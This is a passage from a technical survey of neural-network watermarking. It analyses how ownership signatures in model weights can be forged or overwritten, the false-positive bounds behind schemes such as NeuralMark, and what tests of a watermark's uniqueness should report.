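P = (1/2^n) Σ_{i=0}^{n−t} C(n, i),

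where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i bits are wrong. With four bits and at most one error allowed, there are 1 + 4 = 5 passing patterns out of 16, so P is 5/16.

For 256 bits, the 2025 version of the paper sets the threshold at 88.28% and puts the chance of reaching it below 1 in 2^128. The chance is actually slightly higher, about 1 in 2^126, because 226 matching bits are enough. The version in the 2026 proceedings of AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference, raises the threshold to 88.29%. A claimant then needs 227 matching bits, which lowers the chance to about 1 in 2^129, but either chance is far too small for Bob to have any hope.

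The verifier can't demand all 256 bits, because an honest signature may be damaged. In one overwriting test with a high learning rate, Alice's detection rate fell to 92.18%, or 236 bits. With eight rounds of filtering in the same test, it fell to 89.84%, or 230 bits, three more than she needed. An owner might therefore ask for a lower threshold, or for a shorter signature that is easier to embed. The table applies the formula to a few such choices, assuming Bob can try a thousand keys a second, a plausible speed for one computer.

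| Signature length | Matches required | Chance per key | Average time to forge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 bits | 227 | 1 in 2^129 | 2 × 10^28 years |
| 256 bits | 192 (75%) | 1 in 4 × 10^15 | 130,000 years |
| 256 bits | 160 (62.5%) | 1 in 26,000 | 26 seconds |
| 64 bits | 57 | 1 in 26 billion | 10 months |
| 32 bits | 29 | 1 in 782,000 | 13 minutes |
| 32 bits | 24 (75%) | 1 in 286 | under a second |

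The 57 and 29 matches are the fewest that meet the 88.29% threshold at those lengths. A percentage alone is therefore a poor measure of security, because nearly the same percentage that makes a 256-bit signature unforgeable lets Bob forge a 32-bit one within minutes. The 64-bit row matters because Yao and colleagues tested accuracy at that length, among others. Forging a 64-bit signature takes ten months on one computer, but only about a day on 300. Even the 75% threshold for 256 bits leaves little margin, since a large cluster that tried a billion keys a second would need only about 47 days.

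### A gap in the bound

In their proof, Yao and colleagues assume that the hash output is uniformly distributed and conclude that each bit matches with probability ½. The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the filter makes the reading depend on the hash too, and Bob can choose a key that exploits that dependence.

A two-bit signature is enough to show the problem. Suppose there is one round of filtering and the key has a single row. If the key hashes to 10, the filter keeps the weights in odd positions, and if it hashes to 01, the filter keeps those in even positions. If the odd-position weights average 0.3 and the even-position weights average −0.2, the key (1, −1) reads 10 from the first group and 01 from the second, so it passes with either hash. Bob can change the last decimal of an entry to get a new hash without affecting the reading. Each attempt passes with probability ½, while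 the formula gives ¼.

With 256 bits and four rounds, whether a weight survives depends on many bits at once, so the connection should be much weaker. Yao and colleagues didn't test keys built this way, and their figure is reliable only for keys chosen independently of the weights. The verifier could rule out such keys by requiring a public generator to produce K from a short seed, so that Bob can't choose the matrix's entries.

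### The forging test

Yao and colleagues tried to forge signatures for four schemes on ResNet-18. One was a 2024 scheme by Li, Zhao and colleagues, which adds random noise to the marked weights and takes a majority vote over repeated readings.

| Scheme | Method of forgery | Detection rate, CIFAR-10 | Detection rate, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues | Optimised key | 100% | 100% |
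| Voting scheme | Optimised key | 100% | 100% |
| Greedy residuals | Ten random signatures | 50.70% | 52.85% |
| NeuralMark | Ten random signatures | 48.56% | 49.41% |

The first two rows show that noise and voting give no protection against a forger who can optimise the key. The last two rows are much weaker evidence, because even if one random pair in ten passed the test, all ten attempts would still fail about 35% of the time. A 32-bit version of NeuralMark would almost certainly have passed the same experiment, though Bob could break it in minutes.

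Yao and colleagues didn't optimise a key for NeuralMark because they consider this infeasible when the target depends on a hash. That is reasonable for ordinary gradient descent, but it means this test adds very little to the case for NeuralMark, which depends on the binomial bound and its assumptions.

### Trying keys until one passes

Image watermarking researchers had already learned that a hash can't make up for a high rate of accidental matches. Li and Memon, in *Security Models of Digital Watermarking*, describe how Ramkumar and Akansu defeated the hashed patterns of Craver and colleagues. The forger changes the published image slightly, hashes the result to get a pattern, and repeats this with another small change until the detector finds the pattern.

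Adelsbach and colleagues generalised the point in 2003. A forger who can run the derivation himself as often as he likes can keep generating valid watermarks until one produces a false positive in the detector, without inverting the one-way function. The number of attempts he needs depends on the detector's false-positive probability, so a stronger hash function doesn't help. Li and Chang's proof also requires this probability to be low, and they give 1 in 1,024 as an example of a rate that is too high.

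Bob can attack NeuralMark this way, and the earlier table shows how long he would need. The scheme is safe at 256 bits and the higher threshold because false positives are so rare.

This is also why the security of such a scheme needs a number, not just a proof like Li and Chang's about what happens as images grow. In *Practical Security of Non-Invertible Watermarking Schemes*, Li and Memon (2007) argue that exact security matters more in practice, and they accept a slightly weaker definition of security that lets a designer calculate the required parameters.

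A forger who made a trillion trillion attempts to match at least 227 of 256 bits would have about a 1 in 670 trillion chance of succeeding, according to the binomial bound.

### Making the forger ask permission

Adelsbach and colleagues proposed a way to stop the forger from running the derivation. A trusted party uses a private key to compute an approval code for each watermark, which anyone can check with the matching public key. Cryptographers call this code a digital signature, but it is unrelated to the signature in a network's weights. The watermark is a text identifying the owner, followed by the code. Bob can't compute a valid watermark on his own, so he has none to try on the detector.

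In the version they recommend, a single code covers the original image, the owner's text and the key. They also considered using one code for the image and another for the text and key, but then someone with two approved watermarks could combine parts of them into a third. They prove that forging a watermark without contacting the party is as hard as forging the party's codes, because any program that could do the first could also do the second, with the same chance of success and little extra work.

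These codes can be several thousand bits long, more than some image watermarks can carry. NeuralMark could avoid this problem, because Alice can put the code into the text C, and the hash shortens everything to 256 bits. Bob would then need a new code for every attempt, as long as the code covers all the other inputs to the hash. Yao and colleagues didn't try this extension.

The protection weakens if Bob can also contact the party. Because the party can't tell an author from a thief, Bob can request approvals until one happens to match. Adelsbach and colleagues suggest that the party keep a database and refuse to approve an image that resembles an earlier one. Limiting requests would also help. At ten approvals a day, Bob would need about 214 years on average to forge a 32-bit signature with 29 required matches, compared with 13 minutes when he can run the hash himself.

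Li and Memon object that a suitable trusted party may be hard to find. A dated public record requires less of an outsider. In *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026), the owner deposits a hash of the secret with a timestamping service. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) uses the dates of two valid claims to decide between them.

### What the verifier has to fix

The bound assumes that Bob can vary only his key. The verifier must therefore set the layer, the decoder, the hash function and the threshold in advance, and apply the same ones to every claimant.

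Yao and colleagues show how a watermark can be forged if a scheme requires b = H(K) but lets each claimant bring a private filter instead of using b as the filter. Bob takes the identity matrix as his key, so the decoder reads the signs of 256 selected weights. He hashes this matrix to get b′, then picks a filter that selects a positive weight for every 1 in b′ and a negative weight for every 0. His pair passes both checks without any attack on the hash.

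He could do the same if the verifier let him call any collection of weights a layer. Letting him choose among the network's actual layers would still be harmless, but the verifier must not let him choose the hash function, because he could write one that returns the bits he wants for the key he has. The verifier also has to specify how the numbers in K are converted to bytes. Otherwise Alice herself might fail the test, since rounding one entry would change the hash.

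The rule also works when a watermark is checked through a model's outputs instead of its weights. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Watermark Method Based on Vision Reasoning*, train an image generator to turn a secret picture into a scrambled version, which they compute with the hash function SHA-256 and a secret key. A forger can find a picture that produces a chosen output, but that output won't match the picture's scrambled version. The verifier accepts a claim if the output and the scrambled picture score at least 0.9 on a standard measure of similarity. Liu, Hu and colleagues chose this threshold because images that similar look nearly identical, whereas Yao and colleagues derived theirs from a false-positive probability.

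### What Bob can still do

As with keys generated from a seed, Bob can still train a valid pair of his own into his copy. In the overwriting tests by Yao and colleagues, the new signature always had a detection rate of 100%. Alice's also stayed at 100% in the transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, even when the attacker weighted his embedding loss a thousand times more heavily than she had. Under the 2017 scheme, her detection rate fell to 53.90% in the same test. So with NeuralMark both signatures remain, and the verifier can settle the dispute by comparing versions.

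Bob may prefer to make Alice's signature unreadable. NeuralMark uses the weights in a fixed order, whereas the 2017 scheme averages over the filters so that their order doesn't matter. Akimenkov, Obydenkov and colleagues (2026), in *AWA*, reordered the weights of NeuralMark networks without changing their outputs. The decoder then misread 48% of the bits on CIFAR-10 and 44% on Caltech-101. Restoring the order before decoding brought both error rates to zero, but this required comparing the suspect network's activations with those of the original. Alice therefore loses her claim if she hasn't kept her original model, although Bob still can't claim the network himself unless his key passes the hash check.

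Alice also has to reveal her key, because the verifier can't check H(K) = b without K. Anyone who learns K can work out which weights carry the signature and train them to give different bits. They could even present the same key and signature as their own in another dispute, unless the hash also covers Alice's name. Yao et al. and Akimenkov et al. both assume an honest verifier who keeps the key secret, which is a strong assumption if the defendant is entitled to examine the evidence. For image watermarks, Li and Memon point to a zero-knowledge version of Li and Chang's scheme, in which the owner proves that she has a valid key without revealing it.

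## How tests of watermarks came to include uniqueness

Yao and colleagues tested NeuralMark against forgery as well as removal. The first paper on network watermarks had no forgery test, although researchers had by then been forging image watermarks for about twenty years.

### What the 2017 and 2019 papers tested

Uchida and colleagues set five requirements for a watermark. Fidelity means that the mark doesn't make the network worse at its task, and robustness means that the mark survives changes to the model. Capacity is the amount of information the mark can carry. Security means that the mark is secret and unauthorised people can't access, read or modify it. Efficiency means that embedding and reading the mark are fast. The list came from image watermarking, and only fidelity and robustness had to be redefined for networks. They expected two kinds of attack, fine-tuning and compression,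 and thought fine-tuning was more likely because many people build new models on top of existing ones.

A frozen-weight forgery violates none of the five requirements. The network is as accurate as before, and Alice's signature is intact and the same length. Bob never reads or modifies her secret mark, and a fast decoder helps him. A scheme could therefore meet every requirement on the 2017 list and still let him pass the ownership test.

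In 2019, Fan and colleagues judged schemes by fidelity, robustness and invertibility, and referred readers to earlier papers for the other requirements. They noted that one earlier scheme had survived overwriting, but that this did not establish who owned a network containing a counterfeit mark. The scheme in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* could deal with a rival's trigger images only if they were distinguishable from the owner's, and Fan and colleagues said they often are not.

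Their own results for trigger images show why a test of robustness cannot replace a test of uniqueness. After they fine-tuned a marked CIFAR-10 network for CIFAR-100, it still gave the assigned labels to 25.0% of the genuine trigger images and 27.8% of the forged ones. After fine-tuning for Caltech-101, the figures were 43.6% and 46.8%. The differences are small, but a verifier who favoured the more robust mark would have chosen the forged one both times.

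Resistance to forgery has since become a standard criterion for watermarks. *VertMark* lists seven criteria that researchers typically use, including reliability, which means that the test doesn't flag unmarked models, and unforgeability, which means that the mark belongs uniquely to the owner's identity and secret key. It rates two of four earlier methods as unforgeable. The summary of its own experiments mentions effectiveness, reliability, fidelity and robustness, but not unforgeability. The argument for its unforgeability rests on its design, in which a private-key operation and a hash choose the trigger words. A scheme can therefore be rated unforgeable because its key is tied to the owner, even if nobody has tried to forge its mark.

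Most tests still measure robustness. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, list the usual ones as fine-tuning, pruning, compression, overwriting, distillation and model extraction. They also present CANON, a program that undoes the dummy-neuron attack. It made the watermark readable again in every test and, unlike the 2023 repair, doesn't need the owner's original model. CANON helps Alice if Bob has scrambled her network, but it doesn't prevent forgery. If Bob computed his key from her original weights, restoring them should make his signature readable again too.

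### Marks that nobody can remove but anybody can add

*From Weak to Strong Watermarking* (Hopper, Molnar and Wagner, 2007) separates two security goals that watermark designers had often treated as one. A non-removable embedding is a mark that nobody can remove without badly damaging the object. A strong watermark must also resist copying and forgery, so that the detector responds only to objects that resemble something the owner marked.

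Strong watermarking has been described as a game between a film studio and a hacker. The hacker can have the studio mark films and see the results, and can check any film for a mark on a DVD player. The studio also releases its own marked films. The hacker wins by removing the mark from one of these without spoiling the film, or by making a film that the player treats as marked although the studio never marked anything like it. A non-removable embedding only has to prevent removal.

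Hopper and colleagues prove that a mark can meet the weaker goal and fail the stronger one. Suppose a scheme has hidden marks that nobody can remove, and a plain tag with the same text is then added to every marked file. The new decoder reads the hidden mark if it finds one and the tag otherwise. The hidden marks are still as hard to remove, but anyone can now copy the studio's tag onto an unmarked film, and the decoder will attribute that film to the studio.

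Tests of removal can't detect this flaw. Hopper and colleagues note that many papers on image watermarks measured only how many bits were wrong after limited distortion. StirMark, a widely used set of tests, resizes, resamples and slightly shifts images, so it also tests only removal.

A change that makes a watermark harder to remove can also make it easier to forge. Suppose the owner embeds m marks with independent keys, and an attacker can remove any one of them with probability r or insert a false one with probability f. If the detector accepts an object with at least one of the marks, the attacker must remove all of them, and his chance of doing so is about r^m. But his chance of inserting a mark that passes can rise to as much as mf. With two marks and r = f = 10%, the chance of removal falls to about 1%, while the chance of a successful insertion may double to 20%. A paper that reported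 only removal would present this as an improvement. If the detector requires every mark, removal becomes easier than with a single mark, and forgery becomes harder.

Hopper and colleagues show how to alternate the two rules so that both chances fall, provided they are low enough to begin with. That doesn't help against the 2019 attack, in which f is 1, because if the verifier demanded ten signatures, Bob would run his search ten times.

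Even the strong definition from Hopper and colleagues doesn't cover a frozen-weight forgery. In their game, the studio draws its key at random and the hacker looks for an object that passes, whereas Bob already has the object and looks for a key. They consider attacks in which the attacker chooses the key important, but leave them for later work. A proof that a network watermark is strong in their sense would therefore not protect Alice from Bob if the verifier lets him choose any key.

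They also show how to turn a non-removable embedding into a strong watermark with the help of a trusted party. The owner encrypts the original and registers it with the party, then embeds the identifier and approval code that the party returns. The detector reads these, looks up the original, embeds the mark in it again and checks that the result resembles the disputed object. The party publishes a list of registrations each day, so it rarely has to take part in a check. It issues identifiers in ascending order, which would also let a verifier see which of two claimants registered first. However, embedding the mark again in a neural network could mean repeating the training.

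### The copy with only one signature

The main counterargument is that a second signature in a stolen network is evidence for the owner. In 1998, Ratakonda and colleagues worked out the conditions under which this holds for images. The owner's mark must be impossible to remove without visible damage, and the owner must have a copy in which nobody else can show a mark, though it may carry the owner's own. They argue that these conditions are enough if the owner gives out only marked copies. Every other copy then contains the owner's mark, and only the owner has a copy in which it is the only mark. They add that the second condition is "much harder to verify in practice".

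Yao and colleagues apply the same argument to networks, so they count an overwriting attack as successful only if it removes the owner's signature. The thief would have to train a new network to get one with only his own signature, and then he would have had no reason to steal the owner's.

Whether the argument works depends on what Bob did. The table assumes that Alice kept a copy of the network from before the theft.

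| What Bob did | Where Alice's signature is readable | Where Bob's signature is readable | Does comparing copies help Alice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in a second signature | Both copies | His copy only | Yes |
| Trained in a second signature and erased hers | Her copy only | His copy only | No |
| Computed a key for the unchanged network | Both copies | Both copies | No |

The argument holds if an attacker trains in a second signature and leaves the first intact. It fails if he also erases the owner's signature, which happened when Yao and colleagues weighted the attacker's embedding loss a thousand times more heavily than the owner's. In the transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, only 49.60% of the owner's bits were still correct under greedy residuals and 59.37% under the voting scheme, far below the threshold they set for NeuralMark. Greedy residuals had resisted the forgery of a chosen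 signature, so resistance to forgery is weak evidence of resistance to overwriting.

*Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein, 2026) found a similar problem with image watermarks. For three of the eight schemes attacked, adding a second mark by the same method made the first almost undetectable. The new mark could usually be read without error, so the last person to mark the image could plausibly claim ownership of it.

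A frozen-weight forgery defeats the argument differently. Bob's key also works on Alice's earliest copy of the finished network, which breaks the second condition of Ratakonda and colleagues. Yao and colleagues allow for this with a separate criterion, under which a forgery succeeds if the counterfeit signature passes verification with the weights unchanged, whether or not the owner's signature survives.

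After seeing Bob's key, Alice could try to repair the argument by training her network a little further until his key no longer works, then presenting the result as a copy with only her signature. But Bob could do the same to her signature after seeing her key, so the verifier should ignore any copy that someone could have made after the keys were revealed.

### What recent papers call an ambiguity attack

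Fan and colleagues used "ambiguity attack" to mean finding a second valid mark in a finished network. Later papers often use it to mean adding a second mark to the network. An owner can show that their mark came first by producing a copy that carries only that mark, and this argument works best when the second mark was added.

| Source | What the rival does | Weights frozen? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
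| Fan and colleagues | Computes a key for a chosen signature | Yes | Detection rate of the counterfeit |
| Yao and colleagues, forging | Computes a key, or tries ten random pairs | Yes | Detection rate of the counterfeit |
| Yao and colleagues, overwriting | Trains in a second signature | No | Detection rate of the owner's signature |
| *DeepTracer* | Trains in a second mark while copying the model | No | Success rates of both marks |
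| Guo and colleagues | Adds a mark, or subtracts one to make a false original | No | An argument, without measurements |

Bulychev and colleagues also describe an ambiguity attack as forging a competing mark on top of the original, though they work on images, not weights. Of the 2025 and 2026 evaluations compared here, only the forging test by Yao and colleagues leaves the weights frozen. Riaño and colleagues also kept the weights frozen in their test of MeMark.

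*DeepTracer* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a black-box watermark for image classifiers. The owner shrinks pictures from four classes, combines them into one picture, and trains the network to give all such pictures the same label. A suspect model counts as stolen if it gives that label to more than 20% of the test pictures. The low counterfeit rates in *DeepTracer* therefore don't bear on the 2019 attack.

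In the ambiguity test, the thief has the owner's training data. He uses 20% of it to embed his own watermark and the other 80% to query the owner's model and train a copy.

| Task | Number of classes | Thief's mark | Owner's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 10 | 11.16% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 9.79% | 95.15% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.89% | 100% |

The thief's rates are almost exactly what guessing would give, 10% with ten classes and 1% with a hundred, so his mark hardly entered the copy. This is surprising, because most of the nine other marks that Yang and colleagues embedded in ordinary classifiers for comparison reached at least 95%. A thief could presumably do as well by finishing the copy first and then training his mark into it. The experiment shows that the owner's mark survives this kind of copying, but it is weak evidence that a thief can't add his own.

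It also leaves out a thief who trains nothing and looks for pictures that the model already labels as he wants. Yang and colleagues choose their own test pictures in a similar way. After training, they keep pictures that get the right label from the marked model and from a simulated stolen copy, but not from an unmarked model, and then take the 2,000 that the copy labels most confidently. This is a sensible way to find reliable test pictures, but it means an honest owner also settles on the final key after seeing the model. The verifier would need another way to tell her selection from Bob's, such as a dated record from before the model's release.

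Guo and colleagues define an ambiguity attack as embedding another, illegal watermark in the model. They consider two rivals but don't report an experiment on either.

Their scheme also shows how much a false-positive probability depends on when the forger chooses the key. The scheme alters rows of a language model's embedding layer, a table with one row of numbers for each piece of text the model can process. The key is a list of secret reorderings of the numbers, with separate reorderings for each of 50 positions. The verifier computes the key's score at each position and compares it with the scores from random reorderings. In one setting, a position counts if the key's score is among the best 20%, and a claim passes if at least 30 of the 50 positions count.

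A key chosen without looking at the model has a 0.2 probability of meeting the threshold at each position, and about a 7 in 10 billion chance of meeting it at 30 or more positions. Guo and colleagues calculate that among 100,000 wrong users, the chance that anyone's key passes is 0.007%.

But if Bob can choose his key after he has the model, he can draw random reorderings at each position and keep the first whose score is among the best 20%. This takes five draws on average, so he needs about 250 draws for a key that passes at all 50 positions. He doesn't need to change the model. The estimate follows from the ranking rule and has not been tested.

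Bob's key could also undermine Guo and colleagues' rule for settling disputes, which favours the party with an unmarked original and a copy with one mark. In the single-user version of their scheme, embedding changes only the chosen rows. If Bob picks other rows, they are the same in Alice's original as in her marked copy, so his key should pass on both. Her original would then appear to carry his mark, although he still has no original of his own.

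### What a test of uniqueness should report

A paper that says a watermark is unique should first list everything a forger may choose after seeing the model. For the 2017 scheme, the list is the whole key and the signature. For Guo and colleagues' scheme, it includes the positions and the reorderings, and for *DeepTracer* it includes the test pictures. Without this list, two papers can both report that they resisted an ambiguity attack even though one let the forger choose the key and the other required the forger to train a new mark.

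The forger in the test should know how the scheme works and use every choice on the list. Yao and colleagues did this for the 2017 and voting schemes, but not for NeuralMark. If the designers think optimisation is impossible, they should still try the best attack they can think of, such as choosing keys that exploit NeuralMark's filter. A failed attack doesn't prove that a scheme is secure, but it lets readers judge how hard the designers tried to break it.

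A report of the false-positive probability needs to include the number of attempts the forger can make. If a complete claim passes by chance with probability p, then at least one of N attempts succeeds with probability at most Np. This bound holds when every attempt starts afresh, as it does when a hash ties the signature to the key, but it badly underestimates the forger's chance of success when he can keep the parts that work and replace the rest, as he can in the scheme of Guo and colleagues.

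Tests on unmarked models are fairly common and help catch honest mistakes. Yang and colleagues tried the *DeepTracer* key on CIFAR-10 classifiers trained in nine other ways, some with different watermarks. The highest success rate was 7.64%, well below the threshold of 20%. An older kind of trigger image came closer to the threshold, reaching 18.56% on an unmarked CIFAR-10 classifier. In *From Bits to Beliefs*, the owner's identity could be recovered from all three marked language models and none of the three unmarked ones.

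These tests all use a key that the owner chose honestly. They should also have a forger try to extract a signature from the unmarked models. If he can do so as easily as from the marked model, a match is not evidence that anyone embedded a watermark. The 2017 scheme would fail this test.

The test should also include models that other people trained independently. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* argues that most ownership schemes focus on dishonest suspects and neglect dishonest accusers, who register evidence designed to match other people's models. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports such attacks on three methods that compare how models answer chosen test inputs. After the attacks, independent models looked about as similar to the accuser's model as reused ones did, or more similar, so a verifier would have wrongly found their developers guilty of theft.

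Finally, a paper should report how much computing time, data and access to the model the forgery requires. An absolute time is more useful than a share of the training time, because that share shrinks as networks grow. For a scheme that no one has forged, the equivalent is the time per attempt multiplied by the expected number of attempts. Yao and colleagues assume that the thief has limited computing power, since otherwise he could train his own network. By that standard, a forgery should take at least as much computing time as training a comparable network. Even this may not be enough if Bob lacks the training data, because then no amount of computing time would let him replace Alice's network.
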